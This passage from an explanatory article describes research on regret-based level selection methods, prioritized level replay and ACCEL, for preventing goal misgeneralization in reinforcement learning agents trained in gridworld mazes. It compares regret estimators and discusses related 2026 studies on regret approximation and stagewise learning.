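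1. About two times in three, it draws 256 new levels from the ordinary generator. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the method estimates its regret in each.
2. Otherwise, it picks levels from the store, favouring those with the highest estimated regret. The agent trains on them with PPO, and the method updates the estimates.

The store keeps the levels with the highest estimates and discards the rest.

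If 1% of mazes have scattered cheese, each new batch contains two or three of them. A corner-seeking agent has almost no regret in the other mazes, so those tend to drop out of the store while the scattered ones stay. Over a full run, the method inspects about 3.1 million new mazes, of which about 31,000 have scattered cheese, several times more than the store can hold. As the agent learns to find the cheese, its regret in these mazes falls, and the method gives priority to mazes where the agent still does badly.

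ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds a third step. After each round of training, it copies the levels the agent has just played, makes 12 small random changes to each copy, and stores the copies in which the agent has high regret. A change might add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so they could produce more distinguishing levels from an existing one but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

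### Two ways to estimate regret

Computing regret requires the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of supplying it.

The first estimator, max-latest, subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return the agent has ever earned in the level. It works in any game but depends on luck. If the agent has gone to the corner in every attempt at maze B, its best return and its average are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is 0.996. The estimate rises only after the agent has reached the cheese by chance.

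The second estimator, oracle-latest, calculates the best possible return exactly. In the two cheese games, a standard algorithm finds the shortest path to the cheese, and in Keys and Chests, a program compares every collection order that could be the best. Oracle-latest therefore needs a complete map of the level and a program written for each game. The researchers included it to imitate a better estimator than anyone currently has for complex environments.

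### Results in the three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with each combination of method and estimator, varying $\alpha$ in the underlying generator from 0.001% to 10%. In Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, all four combinations selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. The same was true in Keys and Chests with exact regret, but not with the max-latest estimate. As $\alpha$ fell, distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of the selected levels, because the methods had fewer of them to find.

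The extra selection was usually enough to change the agent's goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations produced agents that went to the cheese when $\alpha$ was 1%, while domain randomization needed about 10%. Replay with the max-latest estimate was the least robust of the four overall. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, and its agents largely avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive $\alpha$ tested.

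At the lowest of these values, 0.001%, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 mazes with scattered cheese from the generator in a full run of Cheese in the Corner. Domain randomization drew about the same number, and its agents went to the corner. The results differed because ACCEL could return to a maze and train on edited copies of it, while domain randomization used each maze only once. The copies had new walls and starting points but the same cheese position, so ACCEL's agent must have learned to seek cheese in many squares after seeing it in very few.

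Regret-based training also takes longer, at about 80 minutes per run in the cheese games compared with 40 for domain randomization, because the agent has to play levels that it does not train on. But the extra computing alone does not explain the improvement. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization with 1,500 million training steps still did worse at low $\alpha$ than most of the regret-based methods with 200 million.

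Biasing the network towards the proxy, by adding channels that mark the dish, hurt domain randomization but made little difference to the regret-based methods, which selected distinguishing levels about as often as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the bias affects how the agent responds to a level but does not prevent the adversary from detecting its regret.

Results were more mixed when even the distinguishing levels kept the cheese in a small square around the corner. The regret-based methods selected these levels more often, but this only sometimes produced agents that could find cheese anywhere in the maze.

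### Why estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent that collects too many keys is unlikely to earn a high return by chance.

Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.9 and the agent averages 1.5. If its best attempt so far earned 1.8, its estimated regret is 0.3, although its true regret is 1.4. In an ordinary level with ten chests, the same agent might average 2.0 with a best attempt of 2.7, so its estimated regret would be 0.7. The method would then keep the ordinary level and discard the level that could correct the agent.

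ACCEL makes this error worse by copying the levels it has wrongly chosen, so the same biased estimates harmed it more than they harmed replay. ACCEL did well in the same game when it used exact regret, so the problem was the biased estimates, not the edits.

The best results from regret-based training depended on a program that could solve every level, which weakens the case for it as a practical remedy. Regret can be estimated without such a program, but that estimate is least reliable when an agent rarely succeeds by accident, which is also when it pursues a proxy most consistently.

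### When the generator never separates the goals

If $\alpha$ is zero, replay has no distinguishing levels to find. A corner-seeking agent has zero regret in every maze with the cheese in the corner, so sampling more of these mazes doesn't help. The main version of ACCEL has the same problem, because its edits don't move the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested other versions of ACCEL that differed in what the edits could change. The table describes how three of them worked in Cheese in the Corner.

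| Version of ACCEL | What the edits do to the cheese | Can it create distinguishing levels at $\alpha=0$? |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | Leave it in place | No |
| Constant | Move it to a random square with probability $\alpha$, otherwise to the corner | No |
| Unrestricted | Move it to a random square | Yes |

The unrestricted version filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even when the generator produced no such levels. It filled the store with these levels whichever of the two regret estimators it used.

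The constant version did worse than the main version at low $\alpha$, although its edits, unlike the main version's, could create distinguishing levels. When it copied a maze with the cheese away from the corner, it nearly always put the cheese back in the corner, so it rarely made new distinguishing levels from those it had found. A fourth version, which moved the cheese in only some of its copies, performed between the two.

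The success at $\alpha=0$ came from editing as well as selection. Edits could move the cheese, which gave ACCEL a second source of levels, with more variety than the original generator. An equivalent editor for CoinRun would need to be able to move the coin. If it could move only saws and crates, every edited level would still reward running to the right-hand end.

The designer therefore still decides which features can vary, but does not need to know which ones the agent uses as a proxy or how often to change them. A designer might let an editor move every object in a maze game without ever suspecting that the agent relies on the corner. The editor would still produce some mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the training method would select them because the agent's regret on them would be high.

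### Better ways to find informative levels

Newer work has focused on estimating regret, and no published study appears to have repeated the three gridworld experiments with an improved estimator. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that estimates based on the best return so far tend to miss the hardest levels, because they require at least one good attempt at a level. In their example, which resembles Keys and Chests, only a small share of random mazes with a key and a locked door require the agent to use the key to reach the goal.

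Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, estimates regret from the critic's value estimates. If the critic values a position at 0.9 and the agent then earns nothing, the estimated regret can be as high as 0.9, even if the agent has never done well in that level. They found that this method consistently improved on existing estimates. They also found that replay failed in larger environments, because random generation rarely produces the levels that matter there, and that it worked better to build each level while the agent explored it.

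This might help with goal misgeneralization. A critic that has learned to value the corner would predict a reward there, and the gap between predicted and actual reward would flag a maze with the cheese elsewhere. But the critic can be equally wrong about impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. A maze in which a corner-seeking agent never touches the cheese would also score zero. They aimed to find difficult levels, and how the method deals with proxies is not yet known.

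Another score, learnability, has a similar weakness. For a level that the agent completes with probability $p$, it equals $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. A maze where a corner-seeking agent reaches the cheese by accident in one attempt in ten scores 0.09, while an ordinary maze that the agent always completes scores zero. But a maze where the agent never reaches the cheese also scores zero.

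In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied how the agent's goal changes during training. They used a simpler training algorithm than PPO and a version of Cheese in the Corner without internal walls. In one set of runs, the cheese was in a random square in 60% of episodes and in the corner in the rest. Early in training, the agent typically moved up or left at random. It then spent a long period heading for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it lay on the way, before switching fairly abruptly to going straight to the cheese.

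Their theory explains such stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a wider range of nearby network weights performs almost equally well. Its average rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the corner-seeking stage and 329 in the cheese-seeking stage. In an idealized model of learning, the simpler policy has the advantage until the number of episodes, $n$, is large enough that

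$$\frac{n}{\log n}>\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

where $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity between the two policies and $\delta G$ is the difference in their average regret.

If a level-selection method raises the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 50%, following the proxy loses about 50 times as much return on average, so $\delta G$ is about 50 times larger and the agent should abandon the proxy after far fewer episodes. Elliott and colleagues did not test regret-based selection, and they leave open how closely their idealized model matches training by gradient descent. Repeating their experiment with prioritized level replay would test whether the corner-seeking stage becomes as short as the formula predicts.
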